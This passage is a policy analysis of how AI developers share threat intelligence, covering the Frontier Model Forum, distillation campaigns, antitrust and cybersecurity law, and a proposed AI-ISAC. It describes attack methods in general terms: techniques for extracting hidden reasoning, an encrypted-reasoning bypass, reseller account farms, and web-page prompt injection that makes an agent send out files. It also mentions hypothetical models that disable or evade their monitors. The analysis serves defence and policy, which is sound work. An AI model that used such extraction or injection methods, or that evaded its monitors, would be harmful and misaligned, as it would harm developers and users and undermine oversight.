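"Possible misuse" is not limited here to attacks on models. A member could therefore use a shared indicator to look for ordinary criminals among its own customers, even if the sender could not have shared a report about those criminals.

ISACs mostly control who may see an item, which they do with Traffic Light Protocol labels. The forum also restricts what recipients may use the item for, which makes sense because its members sell competing products. If OpenAI describes a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent, Google may use the description to test Gemini and train it to refuse, but not to make Gemini better at chemistry or to persuade a customer that ChatGPT is easier to trick.

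A rule about how information may be used is harder to enforce than one about who may see it. The sender will know that somebody leaked a document if it reaches a newspaper, but may never find out if a lesson from it ends up in a rival's training data. The brief mentions no audits or penalties for using information outside the nine permitted uses. None of the nine expressly covers warning an outsider, such as a hospital that an attacker has targeted, although the agreement may deal with disclosure elsewhere.

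The forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not explained how these systems work, including whether members see who sent each report. Without that information, members can't tell which firms never contribute.

### Who can join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three criteria for membership. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a documented record of safety work, and have "clear intentions to contribute to the FMF". The third criterion is the closest thing to a rule against free-riding in any of the forum's public documents, but a firm can intend to contribute when it joins and then send nothing for two years. "Contribute" may also refer to money or staff as much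 as to threat intelligence.

Each member has one seat on the forum's board, mostly held by heads of policy or public affairs, not the people who investigate malicious accounts. The forum had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and it also works on biosecurity, safety frameworks and research grants. Because it has so few members, it could hardly expel one for not sharing information without losing a large part of the group's view of malicious use.

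In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and to build other channels to governments and industry where needed. Three months later it was still "working to expand" the sharing model. As of 10 September 2026, its list of publications contained no announcement of a new participant and no further update on sharing. A pilot may have begun without an announcement, since the forum would not necessarily name a company that was only trying out the channel.

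### Claimed results and missing numbers

The forum reports that its members have shared information in all three categories. Its February update mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The jailbreak collections are probably the easiest to use, because a developer can run every prompt against its own model overnight and see which ones work.

Members also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from either a legitimate user or a dangerous one. For example, a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to start an epidemic might use the same words to ask how a virus infects human cells. The resources include advice on how models should answer and sets of test questions. They differ from a list of network addresses because the companies are working out a shared approach to a hard problem,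 which every member can use even if it has never seen an attacker send such a prompt.

By May 2026 the forum was calling its first-year results "promising" and crediting the agreement with concrete improvements at member firms, but it did not say which firms had improved or what had changed. The six companies fund the forum, and its claims are general enough to be true whether all six sent warnings every day or only one firm (a contribution rate of 17%) sent a large collection of jailbreaks, which the other five mostly read.

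The forum has not published how many items members share, how many each firm contributes, how long a warning takes to reach the others, or whether anything happens to a firm that shares nothing. The annual report's page on information sharing describes only the agreement and its categories. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing program looks worse than the forum's partly because auditors published a count of its contributors.

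Meserole would probably object to judging the channel by volume, since he asked policymakers in his testimony to "focus on signal rather than volume" so that important warnings don't get lost among technical details. A single jailbreak that works on six companies' models may indeed matter more than a million domain names. The forum could address this by choosing carefully what it counts, rather than publishing nothing. It could report how many members contributed in each category during the year, and how many shared flaws led another member to change its model, without revealing the flaws. With only six members, even totals might let companies guess who had been silent, which some of them might consider an advantage.

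### Distillation as a shared problem

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when a company trains on the outputs of someone else's model, at scale and against the owner's terms of service. Adversarial distillation has been the best-documented test of the forum's channel, because several members have publicly described the attacks.

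A model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before it answers, is often the most valuable thing to copy. Companies usually hide most of this text from users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways attackers can extract it. They can ask the model to explain its reasoning on thousands of hard science problems, or to correct a draft of some reasoning. They can also have it grade another model's answers and justify each grade, which reveals how it judges quality. Teachers and programmers make similar requests for legitimate reasons, so a single prompt rarely proves an attack.

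A developer has to recognise the pattern across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, which many busy programmers could also reach. Much of the traffic came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

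If a distiller spreads its requests across Google, OpenAI and a few cloud services, each company sees only part of the campaign. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts the evidence by what a company can observe: the prompts, the customer's identity, the network the request came from, and behaviour over time. Resellers can disguise the identity and the network and blur the behaviour, but they can't hide the prompts, because the model has to process them. Even so, a developer may be unable to connect the prompts it sees with the rest of the campaign.

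Members also have a stronger motive to share intelligence about model copying than about fraud. A scammer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude does OpenAI no further harm. A Chinese developer that copies Claude can release a cheap model that takes customers from OpenAI and Google, so both companies benefit when Anthropic blocks the copying. In most of the economic models of ISACs, by contrast, a firm gains little or nothing directly from protecting its competitor.

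### Three companies disclose separately

Google and OpenAI made their accounts public on 12 February 2026. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, without naming who was behind it. In a memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, quotes OpenAI as also alleging that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used other companies' routing services to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

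Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed account. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

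So some companies were already comparing their findings by February, which helped Anthropic decide who was responsible. Anthropic also said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It didn't name the partners or say whether any of this went through the forum.

The forum published a brief on distillation the same day as Anthropic's post, which suggests some coordination. But the brief is an introduction that describes distillation methods and the abilities that distillers want to copy, such as coding and scientific reasoning. It accuses no company, gives no figures for any campaign and proposes no joint response.

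### Identifying distillation and countering it

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Two days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) called it an announcement by the three firms and a "strong first step". The word "announcement" seems to be a mistake, because Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and the forum's publication list has nothing from April.

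In June, Meserole described far less cooperation. In his written testimony, he warned that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail without parallel efforts against distillation, and he asked for clearer guidance on what companies could share. In his oral answers, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he said members had "had to take a fairly conservative approach" even to talking about how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation" about countering it because of antitrust concerns.

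The two accounts are compatible, since Bloomberg described sharing meant to detect distillation, and Meserole confirmed that members had discussed how to identify it. They had not discussed a joint response. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a certain reseller's accounts are sending suspicious prompts, OpenAI can look for that reseller in its own logs and decide for itself whether to ban it. If the two companies agree that neither will serve the reseller, or that both will delay releasing a new model so that nobody can copy it yet, they have made a joint decision about whom to sell to or when. Lawyers worry much more about such agreements between competitors than about shared warnings.

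The distinction still lets each member counter distillation alone, using what it has learned from the others. Anthropic tightened its checks on education and startup accounts, which distillers had often exploited, and was working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. But if only one company closes a route, the distiller can turn to another company's model. An early release limited to trusted customers would work only if every developer with a comparable model did the same.

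It is less clear how much information has moved through the forum. "How to identify distillation" might mean a seminar on suspicious patterns or lists of accounts that someone can check the same day. CNAS wrote in June that antitrust and privacy law still restricted developers from sharing live signals, which suggests a seminar. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators, which suggests the opposite, but it may have sent them directly to other companies rather than through the forum.

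Just Security's article goes too far when it says American companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation, unless "stop" refers only to joint countermeasures. Its authors helped develop a legal proposal on the subject, so they have reason to stress how much the law prevents. Meserole was also asking for clearer rules. None of this disproves the legal concern. The article also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may hold the companies back.

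### The campaign of July 2026

OpenAI later gave a more specific example of sharing. In July 2026 it found a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and it published an account on 30 September. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out, so they didn't have to break the encryption themselves.

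The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw about 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which no filter that checks one customer at a time would flag. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had nearly quadrupled in about four days, to 15,000. A warning held for a week of legal review at the company would have arrived too late for another developer facing the same attack.

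OpenAI said the same weakness existed in other companies' models and that it had shared information with groups including the forum. The agreement's first category is meant for this kind of information. OpenAI had fixed the weakness in its own service, but the other companies could fix theirs only if they knew about it. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* also says that the attackers had not gained direct access to stored conversations.

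Neither OpenAI nor the forum has said when the warning went out. If OpenAI sent it in July, the other members had two months to fix the problem before the public heard of it. If OpenAI waited until September, the other members' models stayed exposed until then. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, so people could find it without the forum's help.

### Too few members?

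The usual complaint about the forum is that important companies are missing. The most conspicuous is xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Mahmood testified to the House committee on China in April 2026 that xAI was among the American companies that had accused Chinese ones of distillation. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled, along with Claude, GPT and Gemini. So xAI probably has records of the same groups that the forum's members are trying to trace.

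The agencies urged companies to establish intelligence sharing across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between them. The forum covers only part of that list. CNAS considers the forum a "plausible foundation" for a faster exchange but wants it to admit every major American developer. CNAS would also include routing services such as OpenRouter, which let customers reach many companies' models through one connection, specifically to fight distillation. Just Security objects that the forum also has no startups or smaller companies as members.

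The forum responds that a small group with a narrow subject works better, because its six members are the ones building the technical defences and the right teams can exchange what they need without reading everybody else's reports. It also wants to expand, so it disagrees with its critics mostly about how fast. There is no public information on whether xAI has applied or would meet the safety criterion.

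The forum's argument is strongest for its most dangerous material. A working prompt for weapons instructions could do real harm if it leaked, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. A company with twelve employees may not be able to protect such a file, or may have no model capable enough to need it. The critics have the better case on distillation. Someone who wants to copy a model will use whichever company's model they can get access to, so the group's usefulness depends on how much of the industry it covers. A list of suspicious network addresses is also far less dangerous to share than a jailbreak for biological weapons. The forum could share the two kinds of material with separate groups, using the agreement's existing categories to divide them.

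Wider membership would not solve everything, though, because members differ in their interests and in how freely they can share information. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud services that offer other developers' models, including open-weight ones from the Chinese companies accused of distillation. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon may be able to see activity that Anthropic can't. But as CNAS points out, Amazon promises its customers that it won't pass their prompts or the model's answers to the developer. Anthropic may therefore learn nothing about a campaign that runs through Amazon, even though both companies already belong to the forum.

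CNAS proposes that companies convert suspicious prompts into hashes and compare those, so that they don't have to reveal what customers wrote. Some technology companies already do something similar with terrorist images and videos through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Prompts are harder to match because distillers send thousands of variations, each with a different hash. The companies would need a type of hash that is similar for similar texts, and a matching threshold loose enough to catch the variations without also flagging ordinary users, such as students who ask a chatbot to show its work.

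## Legal protection for sharing among competitors

Meserole's complaint to Congress about antitrust law resembles one that companies defending their networks against hackers made before 2015, when they said they were afraid to warn competitors. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect them. The Act lapsed in the autumn of 2025, was later restored, and will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. As a rough test, if fear of lawsuits was the main obstacle, sharing should have risen after 2015 and fallen when the Act lapsed.

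### What worries a company's lawyers

Suppose an investigator at an AI developer bans forty accounts run by a hacking group and wants to email the details to a rival developer. Her company's lawyer would first consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so good intentions are no defence. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The email would very probably be legal under this rule, but the lawyer can't promise that because the result depends on the facts of each case. A company that loses an antitrust case to a private plaintiff normally has to pay three times the damage.

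The lawyer also considers privacy. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when a company that carries or stores other people's messages may reveal their contents. How far the act applies to chatbot prompts is unsettled, but a cautious lawyer will assume that it might. One of the forty customers may also be a professional security tester with permission to attack his client's network, and he could sue if a second developer bans him because of the email.

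Telling the government carries further risks. A regulator may ask why the developer's security was so poor if the hackers got into its own systems, and a journalist may request the developer's email to the government under public records law.

Incentives also discourage sharing, because a company that emails a warning to a rival bears the cost of any resulting lawsuit, while the rival benefits if the warning stops an attack. Legal review takes time, and according to Just Security, the prospect of it deters busy researchers from asking to share.

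### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that lawyers were advising some firms against sharing threat information with competitors. In April 2014 they issued a joint statement to reassure companies that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Details of an attack are usually technical and reveal little about a company's prices or plans, so exchanging them seldom harms competition. The Justice Department had cleared a sharing plan for the electricity industry on similar grounds in 2000.

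The statement covered only what the two agencies intended to do, so private plaintiffs and states could still sue. Congress removed much of that risk 20 months later with the 2015 Act, which created a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects specified conduct from liability.

The Act allows, but does not require, companies, state and local governments and other non-federal bodies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with federal agencies. Its definition of an indicator is wider than the usual one and includes methods of attack as well as technical traces. The sharing must have a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting computer systems, or the information on them, from a threat or a security flaw.

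| Worry | Protection in the Act | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Exchanging indicators, defensive measures and related help does not violate antitrust law | No protection for price fixing, boycotts or swapping customer lists |
| Privacy and other lawsuits | Courts must dismiss suits over sharing that follows the Act | The sender must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat |
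| Public records requests | Indicators given to the government are exempt from disclosure | The government may still use them for certain purposes, including some criminal cases |
| Regulators | Agencies may not use shared indicators to punish lawful activity | Agencies may use them when writing cybersecurity rules |

According to Just Security, these protections may have changed little about what antitrust law allowed, but they made the law far clearer. That clarity matters in practice because a lawyer who can cite a statute can approve an email within minutes.

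### Before and after

Little data exists from before the Act to compare with what came later. Automated Indicator Sharing can't supply a baseline, because CISA built it to carry out the Act. Its record does show that legal protection was not enough to make participants share. Hardly any of them sent CISA indicators in the early years, although the Act protected them all. Many later left while the Act was still in force, so something other than the law must explain their departure.

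None of this shows that the Act failed. Companies may have shared much more with each other through ISACs and private groups, which the federal count mostly leaves out. The federal program also might not have existed without the Act.

The first lapse began when the Act expired on 30 September 2025 and lasted until Congress ended a government shutdown in mid-November. The second lasted a few days around the start of February 2026. The Act continued to protect information that companies had shared before each lapse, but not information they shared during it.

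Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, has given one of the few public assessments of how sharing has fared without a long-term renewal of the Act. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he hadn't seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had no reason to play down the damage. However, his alliance requires its members to contribute, so they are among the companies least likely to stop.

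His impression fits the idea that a legal change affects newcomers most. An established member has already signed contracts, connected its software and persuaded its lawyers. A company still deciding whether to join has to ask its lawyers now, and they can only say that the protection may end in a few weeks.

The lapses were also a poor test because they were short, most companies probably expected Congress to restore the Act, and the first coincided with a shutdown that disrupted the government's side of the exchange. Daniel reported fewer alerts from CISA over the year, but he attributed this to cuts in staff and funding. An annual count of indicators would barely show a six-week gap, especially in a program where one participant can supply most of the indicators.

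### The council that shielded meetings

Companies lost another protection in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Companies and officials had used the council to discuss threats since 2006. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their records. The council was exempt, so a power company could describe a weakness in its network without making it public.

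The exemption did not protect companies from antitrust suits, and they could still warn each other without the council. But they lost a safe way to talk to the government as a group. There are doubts about whether the council's successor, ANCHOR-CI, will protect such conversations as well. A company's lawyer would want to know who can attend, whether the public can obtain the minutes, and whether regulators who attend may act on what they hear.

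### Renewal by the month

Congress has since renewed the 2015 Act only for short periods. The current deadline comes from Public Law 119-103, which the president approved on 2 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The extension was part of a temporary funding package, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, so the Act's renewal depends on unrelated budget disputes.

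A long renewal has support from both parties and the Trump administration. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act. He wants any long renewal to include a ban on government pressure over what people post on social media. His complaint concerns CISA the agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech, and Senator Gary Peters has accused him of confusing the agency with the Act. (Both go by the initials CISA.)

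Supporters have turned to the annual defense bill. The House version would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's extension, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. They argued that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, leaving defenders less time to consult lawyers. Three weeks later the December deadline still stood, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

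### Three items under the Act's wording

Even a permanent renewal would leave AI developers unsure what the Act covers. Congress wrote it for attacks on computer systems. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that only breach a consumer service's terms.

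A malicious account's network address is the easiest case if the person behind it was hacking. If he used a model to break into a hospital, his address helps identify a cybersecurity threat, and a developer can send it to a rival under the Act. The developer doesn't have to remove the address as personal information, because it relates directly to the threat. If he instead used the model for a romance scam, the same address probably falls outside the Act, because he deceived people without attacking a computer and the developer banned him for breaking its terms of service.

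A hashed prompt is harder to classify because the classification depends on what the prompt does. The Act covers methods of defeating security controls, meaning controls that protect computer systems and their data. A prompt that tricks a model into revealing a customer's password fits this definition much better than a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The jailbreak also seems to defeat a control, but that control protects people, and bypassing it doesn't make the model's own files less safe.

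Prompts used for distillation fall somewhere in between. A prompt that extracts hidden reasoning arguably attacks the confidentiality of information on the developer's system. An ordinary science question gets an answer any customer could buy, and is objectionable because the account is false and the sender plans to train a rival model. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would "absolutely" like Congress to add terms for distillation attacks.

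Hashing a prompt doesn't settle the legal question either. The hash hides the customer's words from a recipient that has never seen the prompt, but the recipient can hash a list of likely prompts and look for matches. A court might therefore treat the hash as information about the contents of a message. If the hash counts as an indicator, the Act overrides other laws that would forbid sharing it. Otherwise, the ordinary privacy rules apply.

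The third item, a pattern of questions about pathogens, is the most likely to fall outside the Act. A user might ask over several weeks how a virus enters human cells, how to grow it and how to keep it alive in the air. The danger is to people's health rather than to a computer system, and the questions may be protected speech. A developer could argue that the Act applies if the user also got past the model's safeguards, but many worrying users won't need to. The Act lets the government use indicators to respond to a threat of death or a weapon of mass destruction, but the pattern would first have to qualify as an indicator before anyone could share it under the Act.

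The developer could still tell the authorities in an emergency, since the Stored Communications Act lets providers disclose messages to the government when someone's life is in danger. That exception doesn't cover telling a rival, even though the user may take his next question to that rival.

### The missing guidelines

Companies also have less general antitrust guidance than before. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000. The FTC majority thought the guidelines relied on outdated policies. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal and later said it was done "entirely out of spite and resentment".

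The guidelines would have given large AI developers limited assurance. In them, the agencies promised not to challenge, under normal circumstances, a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the Frontier Model Forum's six members probably hold much more than that. The withdrawal also didn't stop the members from signing their sharing agreement three months later, in March 2025, though they had started work on it while the guidelines were in force.

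On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance should cover, and suggested information and data sharing as one possible topic. They accepted comments until 24 April. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other organisations asked for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. The same month, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

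The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). When the Chamber asked antitrust experts about AI in November, many still wanted guidance. The delay may be partly because officials don't yet know what the companies want to do. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

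Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Just Security considers this too slow, because a review often takes months and a warning may be urgent. This is a good objection to reviewing individual warnings, but a weaker one to reviewing the rules of a permanent channel. The forum spent about a year preparing its agreement, which was enough time for a review of the rules before members exchanged thousands of items under them.

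### The bill of July 2026

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. Like the 2015 Act, it would protect companies that exchange information and help each other. A Just Security article, written by supporters of the bill who advised its sponsors, lists six risks the bill would cover. The examples in the table don't come from the bill.

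| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Weaponisation or theft, including distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security | A Chinese developer copies a model that finds unknown software flaws |
| Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A user asks how to make a virus spread more easily |
| Certain serious risks to critical infrastructure | AI agents attack a power grid's controls |
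| A large loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI | A model switches off the software that monitors it |
| AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks | An automated researcher makes a model better at evading its monitors |
| Weak protection against unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or that one of the four countries exploits | Spies find a way into an unreleased model |

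This would protect sharing in the pathogen case from antitrust claims. Sharing a hashed distillation prompt would qualify if one of the four countries was responsible and the threat was serious enough, though a developer often can't tell who is behind an account when it first sees the prompt. Sharing the romance scammer's address would still not be protected. The protections that Just Security describes cover only antitrust, so a customer could still sue over privacy.

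The bill would go well beyond information sharing by letting companies agree to delay developing or releasing a model in order to address a covered risk. A joint delay restricts what the companies sell, and safety is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding by engineers would lead to dangerous buildings.

Several safeguards would limit abuse. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. It would need internal controls on its use of what it received, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law, as well as good-faith conduct that was likely to make the risk worse.

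The burden of proof makes this protection weaker than the 2015 Act's. A company may have to go through an expensive lawsuit before it can show that the safe harbor applies, and that expense is much of what its lawyers fear. The requirement of an exclusive purpose is especially awkward for joint defenses against distillation. Anthropic wants to keep powerful models away from hostile governments, and it also wants to stop a cheaper competitor from taking its customers. A plaintiff could argue that any joint defense had both purposes.

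The bill's prospects became linked to a larger request. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate the slowdown. Ferguson answered that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because regulation can keep new competitors out. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later dismissed the companies' efforts as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

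Senators had also tried to use the defense bill, securing a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in it earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No such exemption was in force by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts debated whether Congress should create one.

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes that states authorise cooperation without an act of Congress. Under a long-standing doctrine, federal antitrust law doesn't apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. This might work for agreements to delay a release, which are rare and which an official could review. It would be awkward for threat intelligence, because a state official would have to supervise an exchange that may run day and night.

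### Is the law the real obstacle?

Well-placed sources support the view that legal concerns discourage sharing. Meserole told Congress that antitrust worries had kept the forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say the same in private. The 2014 statement also shows that lawyers had discouraged cybersecurity companies from sharing information that the antitrust agencies considered harmless.

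But the companies are asking for more legal protection, and blaming the law is more comfortable than admitting they don't want to help a rival. An engineer who hears "legal said no" may not know whether the lawyer or a vice president made the decision. The companies' behaviour is also ambiguous. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared antitrust scrutiny, but few companies in any industry would show a competitor an unfinished product.

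The argument that rivalry limits sharing more than the law does rests partly on the fact that the forum's members signed their agreement, exchanged jailbreaks and compared findings about distillation without a new law. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Even where companies already had a clear safe harbor, as in Automated Indicator Sharing, most contributed nothing. Rivalry doesn't explain this very well, though, since many of the participants didn't compete with each other. The effort required and a lack of staff probably mattered more.

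How much antitrust law hinders companies seems to depend on what they want to share or do together. It looks like a small obstacle to sharing network addresses and other technical traces of hacking, so a company that withholds them probably has other reasons. Privacy law may matter more than antitrust law for prompts and account details, and neither new antitrust guidelines nor the July bill would change that. Antitrust law is a serious barrier to joint bans and delayed releases.

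Agency guidance would be an easy way to test whether legal concerns have kept developers from sharing. The Justice Department could announce that developers may exchange hashed prompts to detect distillation, and the forum could publish how many members did so before and after the announcement. If the guidance caused problems, officials could withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

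### Objections to a safe harbor

Privacy advocates opposed the 2015 Act, which Senator Ron Wyden called a surveillance bill by another name. They objected that a company that can't be sued for sharing has less reason to be careful and may send too much information. The Act requires the company to remove only the unrelated personal information that it knows is there. The government may also use the indicators it receives for purposes other than computer security, including investigating fraud and espionage.

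The objection is stronger for AI developers, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A virologist whose questions resemble a terrorist's could quickly lose access to several companies' models and never learn that one company had warned the others. She would have trouble proving what happened, and if Congress copied the 2015 Act's immunity for AI developers, she might be unable to sue any of them.

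Paul's demand is also somewhat relevant to AI, even if his complaint is about the agency called CISA rather than the law. Developers already give governments and social media platforms information about accounts suspected of spreading propaganda. Some of these accounts belong to real people with political opinions, and a broad safe harbor could make it easier for officials to learn who wrote what.

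In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. Another feared that once safety could excuse a restraint on competition, other social goals would be accepted as excuses too. The Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the answers apply less directly to exchanging threat intelligence.

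Sharing can still harm competition if it leads to joint bans. Six large developers that exchange a list of suspected distillers could shut a small foreign company out of most of the best American models. Some companies on the list might be honest startups that buy access through the wrong reseller. The 2015 Act does not protect boycotts, and a new safe harbor could keep that limit. Each developer could also check its own records before banning anyone, which would catch some mistakes and be easier to defend under existing antitrust law.

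## Government plans for an AI sharing center

Even with better legal protection, AI developers would need somewhere to send what they know about malicious use. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a national ISAC for artificial intelligence, but nobody had announced its opening by early December 2026. Two other federal efforts, a clearinghouse for software flaws and a White House task force working on standards for reporting incidents, have moved faster, but neither is mainly a way to exchange intelligence about malicious users.

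### The AI-ISAC

The administration proposed the center in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The plan gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director (part of the White House) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with developers on the security of their models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors.

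"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attackers or protecting everyone else from attackers who use AI. Cybersecurity Dive expects the center to cover both, since its examples include flaws in AI models as well as sophisticated phishing and autonomous malware. AI isn't officially a critical infrastructure sector, so it's unclear whether OpenAI and Google would be full members or would only supply information to banks and power companies.

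Each existing ISAC serves a sector, and the AI center would be the first to serve a technology. Companies in one sector tend to use similar equipment, so an alert that helps one often helps others. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patient notes has much less in common with the company that trained the chatbot. The hospital needs to know what to block, while the developer needs to know which accounts to investigate.

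Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, gave the last detailed public update on 3 February 2026. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him describing "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and no known timeline. He was still looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. More than six months after the plan came out, officials had apparently not decided who would run the center.

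Andersen said the government didn't want to copy what private companies already had. He also wanted to design the center well enough that the industry wouldn't later feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". But the largest developers already had one in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had signed their agreement ten months earlier. An AI-ISAC would either duplicate the forum's work or need to give developers another reason to share information with it, such as access to the government's own intelligence.

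CyberScoop's collection of stories about the AI-ISAC lists nothing newer than Andersen's remarks, so the memo may still be circulating among the agencies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Action Plan also told agencies to prioritize sharing information about AI vulnerabilities with companies, which they can do through existing channels without waiting for the memo.

A private body had already used the name AI-ISAC in 2024. It is separate from the center the government proposed in the Action Plan, so its existence doesn't mean that the proposed center has opened.

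### The playbook of January 2025

Six months before the Action Plan, CISA published a more modest approach in its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report AI security problems through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's existing partnership with industry. AI developers including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI helped write it.

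Suppose a developer discovers that someone has planted hidden instructions on web pages that make its AI agent send out customers' files. The playbook has a checklist of what to report, such as what happened and which systems it affected. The developer can add a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit who sees the report. CISA's staff then analyse the report, compare it with other information and decide whom to warn. Another developer whose agent reads the same pages could block the instructions before they do harm. In a serious case, CISA can also bring companies and agencies together to plan a response.

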